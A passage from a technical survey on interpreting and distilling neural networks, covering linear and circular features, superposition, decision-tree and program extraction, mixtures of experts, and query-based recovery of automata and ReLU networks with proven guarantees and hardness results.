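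*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a separate argument that attributes linear representations in these models to next-word prediction combined with the implicit bias of gradient descent. Implicit bias is gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

### Features that are not single directions

Some features of language models take up more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. They searched for such features by grouping similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Days of the week and months each lie in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do years in GPT-2.

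The larger models also use these circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent task with months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then moved the starting day's point on the circle to another day's position and set the rest of the activation at that word to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

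A circle is compatible with a broad reading of the linear representation hypothesis, as Engels and colleagues point out, because it lies in a plane and two weighted sums give the position on it. The yes/no features that a decision tree needs are harder to obtain. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle and the network encodes the day in no other way, the best weighted sum for "the day is Monday" accounts for only a third of that feature's variance, well below what the tree algorithm requires. A straight line can still separate Monday from the other six days, so a classifier that only has to get the answer right would succeed.

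How much this matters depends on how common such features are. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues don't know whether other interpretable examples are rare or their method misses them.

### ANDs that the network never uses

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that two features can each be separable by a hyperplane even though no single further layer makes their AND separable, so separability is too weak a basis for further computation. If weighted sums reproduce both features within a small error γ on every input, two neurons are enough to make the AND readable in the same sense. Boix-Adserà's assumption is the case γ = 0 with a norm bound added.

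Hänni and colleagues also show that this stronger kind of encoding can arise for features that a network's task does not involve. They consider m input bits, at most s of which are 1, and the ANDs of all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of bits. Each neuron in their construction reads a random subset of the bits and outputs the number of 1s in it minus one, or 0 if that is negative. Because few bits are 1, most neurons output 0. A probe tests whether two particular bits are both 1 by averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both.

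For fixed s, a layer with on the order of log^8(m)/γ² neurons encodes the AND of every pair. A wide enough layer with random, untrained weights does too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why linear probes can recover arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models, as Samuel Marks found in 2024, since the XOR of two bits is their sum minus twice their AND. Because random weights can be enough to encode a clause, finding one with a probe is weak evidence that the network uses it.

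The formula gives fewer neurons than one per pair only when the number of bits is very large. For a million bits and γ = 0.1, using natural logarithms and no constant factor, it gives about 1.3 × 10^11 neurons, compared with 5 × 10^11 pairs.

Far fewer ANDs can influence the rest of a network. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study how many neurons a network needs to compute any chosen list of ANDs and pass the results on in compressed form. The network's parameters must specify the list, which takes on the order of log m′ bits per entry for a list of m′ entries. A layer of n neurons has about n² parameters, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n ANDs. For 1,000 neurons this is about 100,000, ignoring constants. The limit doesn't apply to Hänni's layer because that layer encodes the AND of every pair, and the probe's weights,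 rather than the network's, specify which pair to read.

Storing features requires far fewer resources than computing them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that if few features are active at once, one layer can store a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, and the next layer can still read them.

### What a norm bound allows

A bound on τ could in principle filter out such incidental ANDs. Boix-Adserà's packing lemma states that, for coin-flip inputs, the number of clauses with k tests that weighted sums can approximate is at most

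2^(3k+4) · τ² · (average of ‖φ(x)‖²).

The ANDs in Hänni's construction have small norms. A probe averages about log⁴ m neurons, so its squared norm is about 1/log⁴ m. The s active bits form about s²/2 pairs, and each pair switches on about log⁴ m neurons, so ‖φ(x)‖² is about (s²/2) log⁴ m. The product of the two squared norms is therefore about s²/2, which does not depend on m. With a million bits and s = 10, the product is 50 and the layer encodes 5 × 10^11 ANDs, whereas the lemma would allow at most 51,200 for coin-flip inputs.

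The results don't contradict each other, because coin flips set half of the bits to 1, a case Hänni's theorem doesn't cover. Substituting s = m/2 into the theorem's formula anyway gives a product of order m², in line with the lemma. Adler and Shavit also note that without sparsity, computing pairwise ANDs in one layer with substantially fewer neurons than ANDs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption about computing time.

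The norm filter therefore works for dense inputs, but features in language models appear to be sparse. Boix-Adserà's algorithm always probes on coin-flip inputs, even when D is a different distribution. This keeps the filter valid, but a network trained on sparse data may not encode its tree on dense inputs absent from its training data. Probing on samples from D would avoid that problem but lose the guarantee on the number of clauses.

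The filter is also loose at moderate sizes. For d = 100, the lemma allows all 1,293,600 three-test clauses to pass once the product of τ² and the average squared norm exceeds 158. For clauses with k tests, this threshold grows like d^k when k is fixed, so the bound becomes useful only for longer clauses or larger inputs.

The second phase of the algorithm limits the effect of clauses that pass the first phase but aren't part of the hidden tree. It uses samples from D to estimate how well each possible leaf would agree with the source model, then picks the tree with the highest total agreement. An irrelevant clause adds to the running time but enters the tree only if it helps to match the source model's outputs. The distillation guarantee therefore doesn't depend on whether the network uses the clauses it encodes, although a claim that the tree describes the network's own computation would.

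### Networks trained to match another network's outputs

Many networks that people might want to distil are themselves distilled from larger ones. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) examines whether linear structure survives distillation. It studies models whose last layer computes a vector f(x) and which give each possible answer a score, called a logit, that is a weighted sum of the entries of f(x). The logits determine the probability of each answer. If two such models have vectors with the same number of entries and give exactly the same probabilities, then under a mild condition an invertible linear map turns one model's f(x) into the other's, so any feature that is linear in one is also linear in the other.

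The conclusion can fail when the probabilities are only close. Standard distillation minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights errors by the larger model's probabilities, so very unlikely answers contribute almost nothing to it. Lowering an answer's probability from 10^−6 to 10^−9 changes the divergence by less than 0.00001 but shifts its logit by 6.9 relative to the others. Many such shifts can rearrange the last layer while the predictions barely change. If every probability is at least p, the mean squared difference between the logits is at most 4(ln p)²/p times the divergence. At p = 0.001 this factor is about 190,000, so the bound has little practical value.

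Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained to minimise the KL divergence with students trained to match logits. They measured similarity to the teacher's last layer by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the two are linearly related.

| Data set | Training method | Accuracy | Similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic, 7 classes | absolute logit difference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
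| CIFAR-100 images | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 images | absolute logit difference | 0.492 | 0.767 |

On a third data set, of bird images, they trained the teacher so that linear probes could also recover 33 attributes such as crest colour. Probes on the KL-trained students did only slightly better than guessing, while probes on students trained to match absolute logit differences came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. However, on the synthetic and bird data the logit-matched students also ended with lower KL divergence, so some of the KL-trained students' shortfall may reflect incomplete training. The experiments also cover only the last layer. Boix-Adserà's φ normally includes all internal activations, so a feature missing from the last layer might still be readable earlier in the network.

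Even an exact match of outputs does not preserve the norm bound. An invertible linear map can shrink one direction a thousandfold, and a probe then needs a coefficient a thousand times larger to read the same feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses with different criteria for when two representations are equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues treat representations as equivalent if an invertible linear map connects them. Boix-Adserà's version with a fixed τ is stricter, because stretching the activations can change τ, although rotating them does not.

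## Target classes richer than a single tree

A small decision tree can match a function only if a few input bits determine the function's output on most inputs, but a single neuron can combine all its inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 if at least 51 of 101 input bits are 1. A tree that computes this exactly must test at least 51 bits on every path, so it has at least 2^51 leaves, about 2 × 10^15. A tree that tests ten bits on every path has 1,024 leaves and is right on only 60% of uniformly random inputs. Networks for images and text combine thousands of inputs, so probably few of them are close to a tree that a person can read.

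A richer target class can contain short descriptions of such functions. In a programming language that can count, the example takes one line. But a richer class is harder to search, and proven guarantees are scarce. Theorists have extended the guarantee for trees to a family of graph algorithms. For the layers of language models and for programs, the evidence is mostly experimental.

### Graph algorithms

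Many graph algorithms apply one small rule repeatedly. For example, to check whether a path of at most two edges connects vertex 1 to vertex n, an algorithm can give vertex 1 the bit 1 and every other vertex the bit 0. In each of two rounds, a vertex's bit becomes 1 if the vertex or one of its neighbours has a 1. Vertex n ends with a 1 exactly when such a path exists.

Thien Le and Melanie Weber study distillation into local-iteration algorithms in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*. In such an algorithm, each of the n vertices holds one bit, all the bits are updated simultaneously for l rounds, and vertex n's final bit is the output. Each vertex updates its bit using a decision tree with s nodes and depth r, and the tree can differ from vertex to vertex. Graph neural networks have the same structure, since each layer updates every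 vertex using the values at its neighbours.

A single tree for the whole computation can be far larger than the rule. Le and Weber prove this for two-step reachability, using graphs in which every edge touches vertex 1 or vertex n. Each of the other n − 2 vertices therefore has a pair of possible edges, one to vertex 1 and one to vertex n. The answer is no exactly when the direct edge from 1 to n is missing and every pair lacks at least one edge. Three of the four settings of a pair lack an edge, so the answer is no for a fraction (3/4)^(n−2)/2 of these graphs. A leaf that outputs 0 (no) is correct only if the tests on its path show that the direct edge is missing and that every pair lacks an edge. This takes at least n − 1 tests, so each such leaf covers at most a fraction 2^−(n−1) of the graphs. The tree therefore has at least (3/2)^(n−2) leaves, or about 1.8 × 10^17 for 100 vertices.

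This count applies to exact trees. If an independent coin flip decides each possible edge, the answer for 100 vertices is almost always yes, so a single-leaf tree that always answers yes is accurate. But small trees fail on other distributions. Take 102 vertices with no direct edge, and give each of the 100 pairs exactly one of its two edges, chosen at random. Then, in half of the graphs, add the missing edge of one random pair, which changes the answer to yes. A tree with 1,000 leaves tests fewer than ten pairs on average, so it finds the added edge at most 10% of the time and is right on at most 55% of the graphs.

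To distil a network into a local-iteration algorithm, Le and Weber adapt Boix-Adserà's two-phase method for trees. For each path clause b of the rule, they write A^l[b] for the output of the l-round algorithm with b in place of the rule. Local-iteration alignment is the linear representation assumption applied to these outputs instead of the clauses, again with norm bound τ. For example, if b is "vertex 4's bit is 1", every vertex copies vertex 4's bit in each round, so A^l[b] is vertex 4's starting bit.

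Le and Weber prove that, under this assumption, distillation takes time polynomial in s^n, 2^(nrl), 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and the size of the representation. They note that this is efficient only for a fixed number of vertices, a constant number of rounds and shallow rules. Their experiments use six vertices and six rounds, so at depth 2 the factor 2^(nrl) is 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21. A simple graph on six vertices has 15 possible edges, which together with six starting bits makes 2^21 inputs, about two million. Running the network on all of them would take far less computation. The theorem is therefore useful only if the rule can also test many more input bits, which Le and Weber allow.

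The paper compares local-iteration alignment with unrolling, which means writing out all the rounds as one tree and distilling that tree with the earlier algorithm. Local-iteration alignment needs fewer features. It uses only one per node of the rule, whereas an unrolled tree can have on the order of 2^(nrl) path clauses that the network must represent. Both methods can run in time polynomial in 2^(nrl). Unrolling does so if the tree works out all n bits of one round before starting the next, which takes at most nr tests per round and nrl in total. If the tree instead expands each test of a vertex's bit into the tests that produced it, the depth grows to about r^l and the time to 2^O(r^l). For r = 3, l = 6 and n = 6, r^l is 729 while nrl is 108.

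The proof of the time bound also has a gap. To bound the number of clauses that pass the probes, it assumes that a clause with k tests always produces a feature that depends on k bits in a particular way. The clause "vertex 2's bit is 1 and vertex 5's bit is 0" is a counterexample. After one round all vertices hold the same bit, so in the second round the clause fails everywhere and the feature is 0 on every input. The same happens with any longer clause that contains these two tests. All of these clauses pass the probes, because a weighted sum with zero coefficients reproduces the feature. If the rule can test d bits, the number of such clauses with k tests grows like d^(k−2), the kind of growth distillation was supposed to avoid. The algorithm still collects all the correct clauses, but the proof doesn't establish the stated running time.

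The experiments give little support to the assumption either. Le and Weber trained a five-layer network on random rules of depth 2 to 5, with a separate rule for each vertex, and fitted a probe for every path clause. They then ran a simplified version of the algorithm that keeps the k best clauses of each length. In the table, the error of a constant predictor is calculated by assuming that each feature equals 1 as often as its clause is true on uniformly random inputs.

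| Depth of the rules | Average probe error | Error of a constant | Agreement with the network, k = 10 | Agreement with the network, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.206 | 0.179 | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.142 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 64.5% | 70.1% |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 73.6% | 73.9% |

Predicting the best constant gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25 on a feature with values 0 and 1. The probes have a higher error than this at depth 3 and only a slightly lower one at depth 2. The errors at depths 4 and 5 are probably low because long clauses are rarely true. When Le and Weber limited the norm of the probes to 0.001, the errors at depths 2 and 3 rose to 1.94 and 1.27. The all-zero vector satisfies any norm limit and has an error of at most 1, so the fitting procedure had not found the best probe.

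At depth 2 with k = 200, the search probed all 1,734 possible clauses, but the result agreed with the network on only about 75% of inputs, so the bottleneck must come after the search. The second phase was heavily simplified and compared just two candidate trees per vertex here. At depth 3 it had only one candidate per vertex, yet agreement was about 90%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the network gives its more common output, because a constant function might agree with the network almost as often.

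### Mixtures of experts inside language models

Most language models are transformers. They alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer uses all its neurons on every input, whereas a sparse mixture of experts has many small networks (the experts) and a router that activates only a few of them for each input. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adserà (2025) proposes that sparse mixtures of experts can closely approximate the MLP layers of ordinary language models, and tests this by distilling individual layers.

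Whether such an approximation exists depends on the distribution of the layer's inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian with d independent coordinates and fewer than d/2 neurons are active at a time, a mixture cannot closely approximate even the identity function unless the number of possible combinations of experts is exponential in d. For any given set of active experts, the output depends on fewer than d/2 directions of the input, so it cannot reproduce the rest.

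Activations in language models are not Gaussian. Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that each is roughly a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If every input combines at most k nearly orthogonal dictionary vectors, a mixture of experts with one single-neuron expert per dictionary vector can approximate any linear function with only k experts active. In the simplest case, every input is one of d perpendicular unit vectors, and the mixture can reproduce it with one active neuron, while an ordinary MLP needs d. Another theorem covers some polynomial functions. These theorems assume that the router picks the right experts, but they do not prove that a simple router can.

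For the test, Boix-Adserà distilled the middle MLP layer of three small language models (Pythia-70M, Gemma-270M and Pythia-410M) into mixtures of experts. Running Wikipedia text through the earlier layers produced about 4 million activations for training and 200,000 for testing. The mixtures had 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts and a block of always-active neurons. The comparison models were ordinary MLPs with the same number of active neurons. For Gemma-270M and Pythia-410M, some mixtures reproduced as much of the variance in the layer's output as MLPs with eight times as many active neurons.

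As a control, Boix-Adserà repeated the experiment on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and the mixtures had little or no advantage. The layer's weights were the same in both cases, so the advantage must come from structure in the activations beyond their mean and covariance. Sparse combinations of dictionary vectors would explain it, but other structure, such as clusters, might too.

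A mixture for Pythia-70M with 256 active neurons left 2.97% of the variance unexplained when the router chose all 256, and 2.28% when half were always active. Writing the router's matrix as a product of two smaller matrices generally improved results on real activations, even though this restricts what the router can compute.

Counting active neurons leaves out the computation done by the router, which has to score every expert. The MLP layer in Pythia-70M has 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons. Choosing among 10,000 experts takes about as many multiplications as running 1,300 of those neurons, and choosing among 100,000 takes about six times as many as running the original layer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the layer's structure than about reducing computation. It also measures the error in only one layer's output, and small errors in many layers could add up to a large change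 in the model's predictions.

### Programs

RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's operations. These instructions select positions in a sequence, combine values from those positions, and transform the value at each position. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate ordinary trained transformers into a version of this language. They prove that an exact translation exists, and show how to compute it from the weights, provided a fixed linear map can replace each layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations.

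The translation has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the attention heads, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The translation of a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. A second stage removes lines and replaces learned matrices with simple operations, such as a test for equal characters, while trying to preserve the network's outputs. This reduces the program to three lines, which compute the frequency of each character, turn the frequencies into scores and convert the scores into a prediction. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task shrinks from 56 lines to three.

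Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to about 50 symbols. They counted a translation as successful if the final program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of test strings of up to 150 symbols.

| Tasks | The network handled longer strings | The network did not handle longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 translated | 0 of 3 translated |
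| Formal languages | 9 of 14 translated | 0 of 3 translated |

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers that generalise to longer strings often contain short programs. However, their proof covers only the long translation. For the short program, they only measured the rate of agreement, and up to 10% of strings may get a different output. The number of lines can also understate a program's complexity, because a single line may contain a large matrix or a learned function. For instance, the program for sorting integers retains a learned function that the researchers had to interpret by looking at examples.

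Another approach is to train a network that is easy to translate. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) design a transformer in which each attention head learns to copy a number from a single position and each MLP unit combines only two numbers. A search over formulas then finds an expression for each unit. When the task was to output the exclusive or of the last two bits, x and y, the extracted program simplified to x + y − 2xy, which is correct for all four combinations of bits.

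The extracted programs reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. Programs from MIPS, an earlier extraction method for recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time), did so on 21 of the same 24. The benchmark leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search cannot express, so success rates on arbitrary tasks would probably be lower. Zhang and colleagues also extracted accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS cannot handle because it represents the network's internal state with integers. The restrictions that make the new architecture readable also mean that it may need more layers to combine information from many positions as the sequence gets longer.

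Transformer Programs, introduced by Dan Friedman and colleagues in 2023, also restrict the architecture so that the trained network can be rewritten as Python code. Each component starts training with a weighted mixture of possible inputs and gradually settles on one. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* that this last step can greatly reduce accuracy. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2%. On another task, all five networks exceeded 99.8% accuracy during training, but only one produced a final program with 100% accuracy.

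Lee and colleagues also searched for inputs on which the programs give wrong answers. For three of the nine tasks, including sorting, they found no errors on any input within a small size limit. They found errors for the other six. One program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, was correct on every sequence in its test sample but output six when given seven copies of the symbol 4. It counted to seven correctly, but seven was not among its possible outputs because no training example had required it.

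A second counting program with the same architecture failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible sequences of one to seven symbols, or about one in 8,000. A uniform random sample of 2,000 sequences would have a 78% chance of missing all 42. A PAC guarantee at ε = 0.01 under the uniform distribution would permit this many errors. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were correct on every sequence.

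Checking time grows quickly with input length. For one task, an automated logic solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on every input of length eight instead. Code can also be too long to understand. Each program for ranking symbols by frequency has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues traced individual wrong answers through this code but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

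## Recovering automata, neural networks and language models by queries

Translating a transformer into a program requires the transformer's weights. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights secret and only answer queries. Security researchers call it model extraction or model stealing when someone recovers a model from these answers. This is distillation with query access alone, which is enough to distill juntas. Theorists have proved similar results for finite automata, shallow neural networks and language models of low rank.

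### Learning an automaton with L*

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is in one of finitely many states at each step. The current state and the symbol it reads determine the next state, and the final state determines whether it accepts the string. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Its state records whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd, so it switches states when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

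Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, recovers an automaton using two types of query. A membership query returns whether the source accepts a given string. An equivalence query returns whether a proposed automaton matches the source and, if not, a counterexample, which is a string on which the two differ. L* keeps a table whose rows are labeled by beginnings of strings and whose columns are labeled by endings. Each entry is the source's output on that row's beginning followed by that column's ending. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because some ending produces different outputs after them.

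On the two-state automaton, L* starts with the empty string as its only ending:

- The source accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", so "1" must lead to a second state.
- The source rejects "10" and accepts "11". So from the second state, a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the first.

These five membership queries determine the automaton, and one equivalence query confirms it.

L* needs counterexamples when its early queries don't distinguish two states. Suppose the source accepts strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by three. It rejects "1", "10" and "11", so L* proposes a two-state automaton that rejects every string containing a 1. The equivalence query might return "111", which the source accepts. L* then adds the ending "1" to its table, which separates the beginnings "1" and "11" because the source rejects "11" and accepts "111". Six more strings, including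 the counterexample, are enough to complete a table with three states.

Each counterexample adds at least one state to L*'s hypothesis, which never has more states than the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries is polynomial in n, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. Learning from random examples is much harder. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that an efficient algorithm for predicting automata from random examples would break standard cryptosystems such as RSA.

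### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues found no commercial prediction service that answered equivalence queries (*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, 2018). The usual substitute is to draw random strings from D and compare the proposed automaton with the source on each one. Any string on which they disagree is a counterexample. If there is none, L* stops and returns the automaton.

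An automaton with error above ε passes m tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). L* may propose several automata, so the total allowance δ for failure has to cover all the rounds. Allowing a failure probability of δ/2^i in round i keeps the sum below δ, and requires

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

samples in that round. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 369 samples in the first round and 439 in the second. Ten rounds, the most that an automaton with ten states can require, take about 6,800 samples.

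With this change, L* becomes an algorithm for PAC-distillation that needs only queries and samples from D. The accuracy guarantee holds for any source model, because it depends only on the final round of tests. But L* is guaranteed to stop soon only if the source is equivalent to a small automaton.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) applied L* to recurrent networks trained to accept or reject strings. They answered membership queries by running the network. A recurrent network updates a vector of numbers after each symbol, so it resembles an automaton with a huge number of states. For equivalence queries, Weiss et al. divided the possible vectors into regions and treated each region as a state of a second automaton. When this automaton and the one from L* classified a string differently, running the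 network on that string showed which was wrong. If it was the L* automaton, the string became a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, they divided a region further. This method requires more than query access because it reads the network's internal vectors.

In 36 of 54 runs on networks trained with randomly generated automata, the extracted automaton exactly matched the one that produced the training labels. For GRUs, a common type of network, trained on ten-state automata over three letters, the extracted automata agreed with the network on 99.9% of random strings of length 1,000.

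They also compared their search with random testing, using two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. No finite automaton can do this if nesting is unlimited. Each extraction was limited to 400 seconds, and the table shows how often the extracted automaton agreed with the network on the network's training strings.

| Type of network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement | Deepest nesting handled |
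|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | internal vectors | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | internal vectors | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Random strings over 28 symbols rarely contain deeply nested, balanced parentheses, but more than half of the training strings were balanced. A shallow automaton can therefore pass hundreds of random tests and still fail on the training strings. The PAC guarantee applies only to the distribution the tests are drawn from, so someone without samples of realistic inputs cannot use it to predict how well the copy will work in practice.

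L* also has difficulty with networks that only approximate a simple rule, because each irregularity in the network's behaviour can require further states. One network trained to recognise email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but Weiss and colleagues soon found that it accepted "25.net". After 178 seconds, L* had built an automaton with 134 states that was hardly better than guessing on the training strings.

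### How kinks reveal hidden units

A query to a network with numerical outputs can return much more information than a yes or no. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs minus a constant. This function is linear on each side of z = 0 and has a kink there. A network of such units is therefore piecewise linear, and each kink in its output marks a point where some unit's z crosses 0.

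Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

F(x, y) = max(0, x + 2y − 1) − max(0, 3x − y).

Along the line y = 0, the slope of F is 0 for negative x, −3 between 0 and 1, and −2 beyond 1. The kink at x = 1 comes from the first unit. The gradient of F is (−3, 1) just before the kink and (−2, 3) just after it. The difference, (1, 2), gives the first unit's weights. The unit's weighted sum must equal its constant at (1, 0), so the constant is 1.

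The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) have the same kink, so a kink does not identify the side on which the unit is active. The two functions differ only by z, which is linear, so a reconstruction can use either version for every unit and correct the total with a single linear function at the end. Daniely and Granot (2021) use this in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* to avoid trying all 2^k sign combinations for k units.

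### What gradient answers add

Some tools explain a prediction by highlighting the inputs that affected it most, often using the gradient. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies how quickly such explanations reveal the model. For a linear model, one gradient is enough, because it equals the model's weights.

Their theorem covers networks with one layer of h hidden units that have no bias terms and whose weight vectors are linearly independent. With probability 1 − δ, an algorithm recovers the function exactly from on the order of h log(h/δ) queries, each returning the output and its gradient. It searches along a random line for two nearby points with different gradients. The difference between the gradients gives one unit's weights up to a sign, and repeating the search finds the weights of the other units.

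The number of queries does not depend on d and is close to the minimum. With 784 inputs and 50 hidden units, the network has 39,250 weights, and each query returns 785 numbers, so at least 50 queries are necessary in general. Estimating the gradients from ordinary outputs multiplies the number of queries by about d.

In experiments on image classifiers, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method, training a new network to match the outputs and gradients of the old one. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the same type of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. Averaging the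 gradients over slightly altered inputs, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference.

These figures measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of fidelity. The copies also learned from realistic images. When Milli and colleagues instead queried the MNIST network with random noise, 10 queries with gradients gave 84% accuracy, and 10,000 without gradients gave 71%.

### Guarantees for one and two hidden layers

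Linear independence is a restrictive condition, because it fails whenever a network has more hidden units than inputs. Daniely and Granot replace it with a general-position condition, which excludes coincidences such as two kinks in the same place. A parameter δ measures how far the network is from any such coincidence. (Here it is not a failure probability.) For one hidden layer of k units, their algorithm recovers the function exactly with on the order of

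k log(1/δ) + kd

queries. Almost every network satisfies the condition for some δ, and a tiny random change to the weights makes δ large enough for polynomial time.

They prove a similar result for two hidden layers, which they call a three-layer network because they count the output layer. Kinks from the first layer lie on flat surfaces in the input space. The input of a second-layer unit is itself piecewise linear, so its kink surface can bend where it meets a first-layer kink. The algorithm works out which layer each kink belongs to, recovers the first layer, and then treats the second as a network with one hidden layer. This requires two further conditions:

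- The first layer has no more units than there are inputs.
- The output always changes when any single first-layer value changes slightly. This holds for most networks whose second layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first.

Both of Daniely and Granot's guarantees assume exact arithmetic. Their search compares outputs at inputs about δ² apart. If δ is 2^−100, the inputs differ by about 2^−200, far below the precision of an ordinary numerical interface. The logarithm in the formula keeps the number of queries small, but each answer may need hundreds of correct digits.

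Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, need no general-position condition. They show why learning without one is difficult, using a network of three units whose output is 0 everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + w. The slope is 0 on both sides of the bump, so comparing slopes in a binary search doesn't reveal which half contains it. If the bump is 0.001 wide and lies somewhere between −1 and 1, finding it can take about 2,000 queries, whereas binary search would locate an ordinary kink to that precision in 11 steps. Daniely and Granot's conditions exclude this case by requiring every linear piece along a search line to follow a different formula.

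Exact recovery is impossible with a limited number of queries if bumps can be arbitrarily narrow. Chen, Klivans and Meka therefore ask only for a small mean squared error when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. A bump 0.001 wide with slopes of 1 and −1 contributes less than 10^−10 to this error, so the algorithm can usually ignore it. A very steep bump can add a lot to the error even if it is narrow, so the running time has to depend on a bound on the weights.

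Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm divides a random line into short intervals and estimates the gradient in each. The differences between these gradients give candidate units, and linear regression combines them to approximate the network. The hardest part of the proof concerns clusters of nearly identical units whose effects almost cancel. The paper shows that a much smaller network can approximate such a cluster, so the algorithm does not have to identify each unit in it. The running time and number of queries are polynomial in the number of inputs and units, the bounds on the weights and constants, and 1/ε.

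### Why depth makes extraction hard

These methods cannot extend to every deeper network if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove two hardness results in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. One is that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random Gaussian examples if learning with rounding, the problem of recovering a secret vector from rounded weighted sums, is hard. This doesn't contradict Daniely and Granot's result for two hidden layers, because their algorithm chooses its own inputs and their conditions exclude some networks.

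Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove that deeper networks are hard to learn even with queries. They start from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient learner can predict without the key. Such a function takes bits as inputs, but a ReLU network takes real numbers, so a learner might learn more by querying points between the bits. The construction prevents this by using only the sign of each input. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it cannot compute a sign exactly near 0, so the network includes extra units that detect inputs near 0 and force the output to 0 there.

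Anyone can then answer a query to this network by making one query to the pseudorandom function. An efficient learner that succeeded on the network would therefore also succeed on the pseudorandom function, which is impossible by assumption. So no efficient learner can achieve a mean squared error of at most 1/16 on the network.

If a pseudorandom function needs L hidden layers, the construction needs L + 2. A known pseudorandom function needs four hidden layers and is based on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which underlies many encryption schemes. Under this assumption, networks with six hidden layers are therefore hard to learn, even with queries. The learning with errors assumption also implies hardness at some fixed depth. The table compares these results.

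| Result | Hidden layers | Conditions | Guarantee with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | 1 | independent weight vectors, no constants | exact recovery |
| Daniely and Granot | 1 | general position | exact recovery |
| Daniely and Granot | 2 | general position, narrow first layer, no flat directions in the second | exact recovery |
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | 1 | bounded weights, Gaussian inputs | small average error |
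| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | 6 | Diffie–Hellman assumption, worst-case weights | no polynomial-time algorithm |

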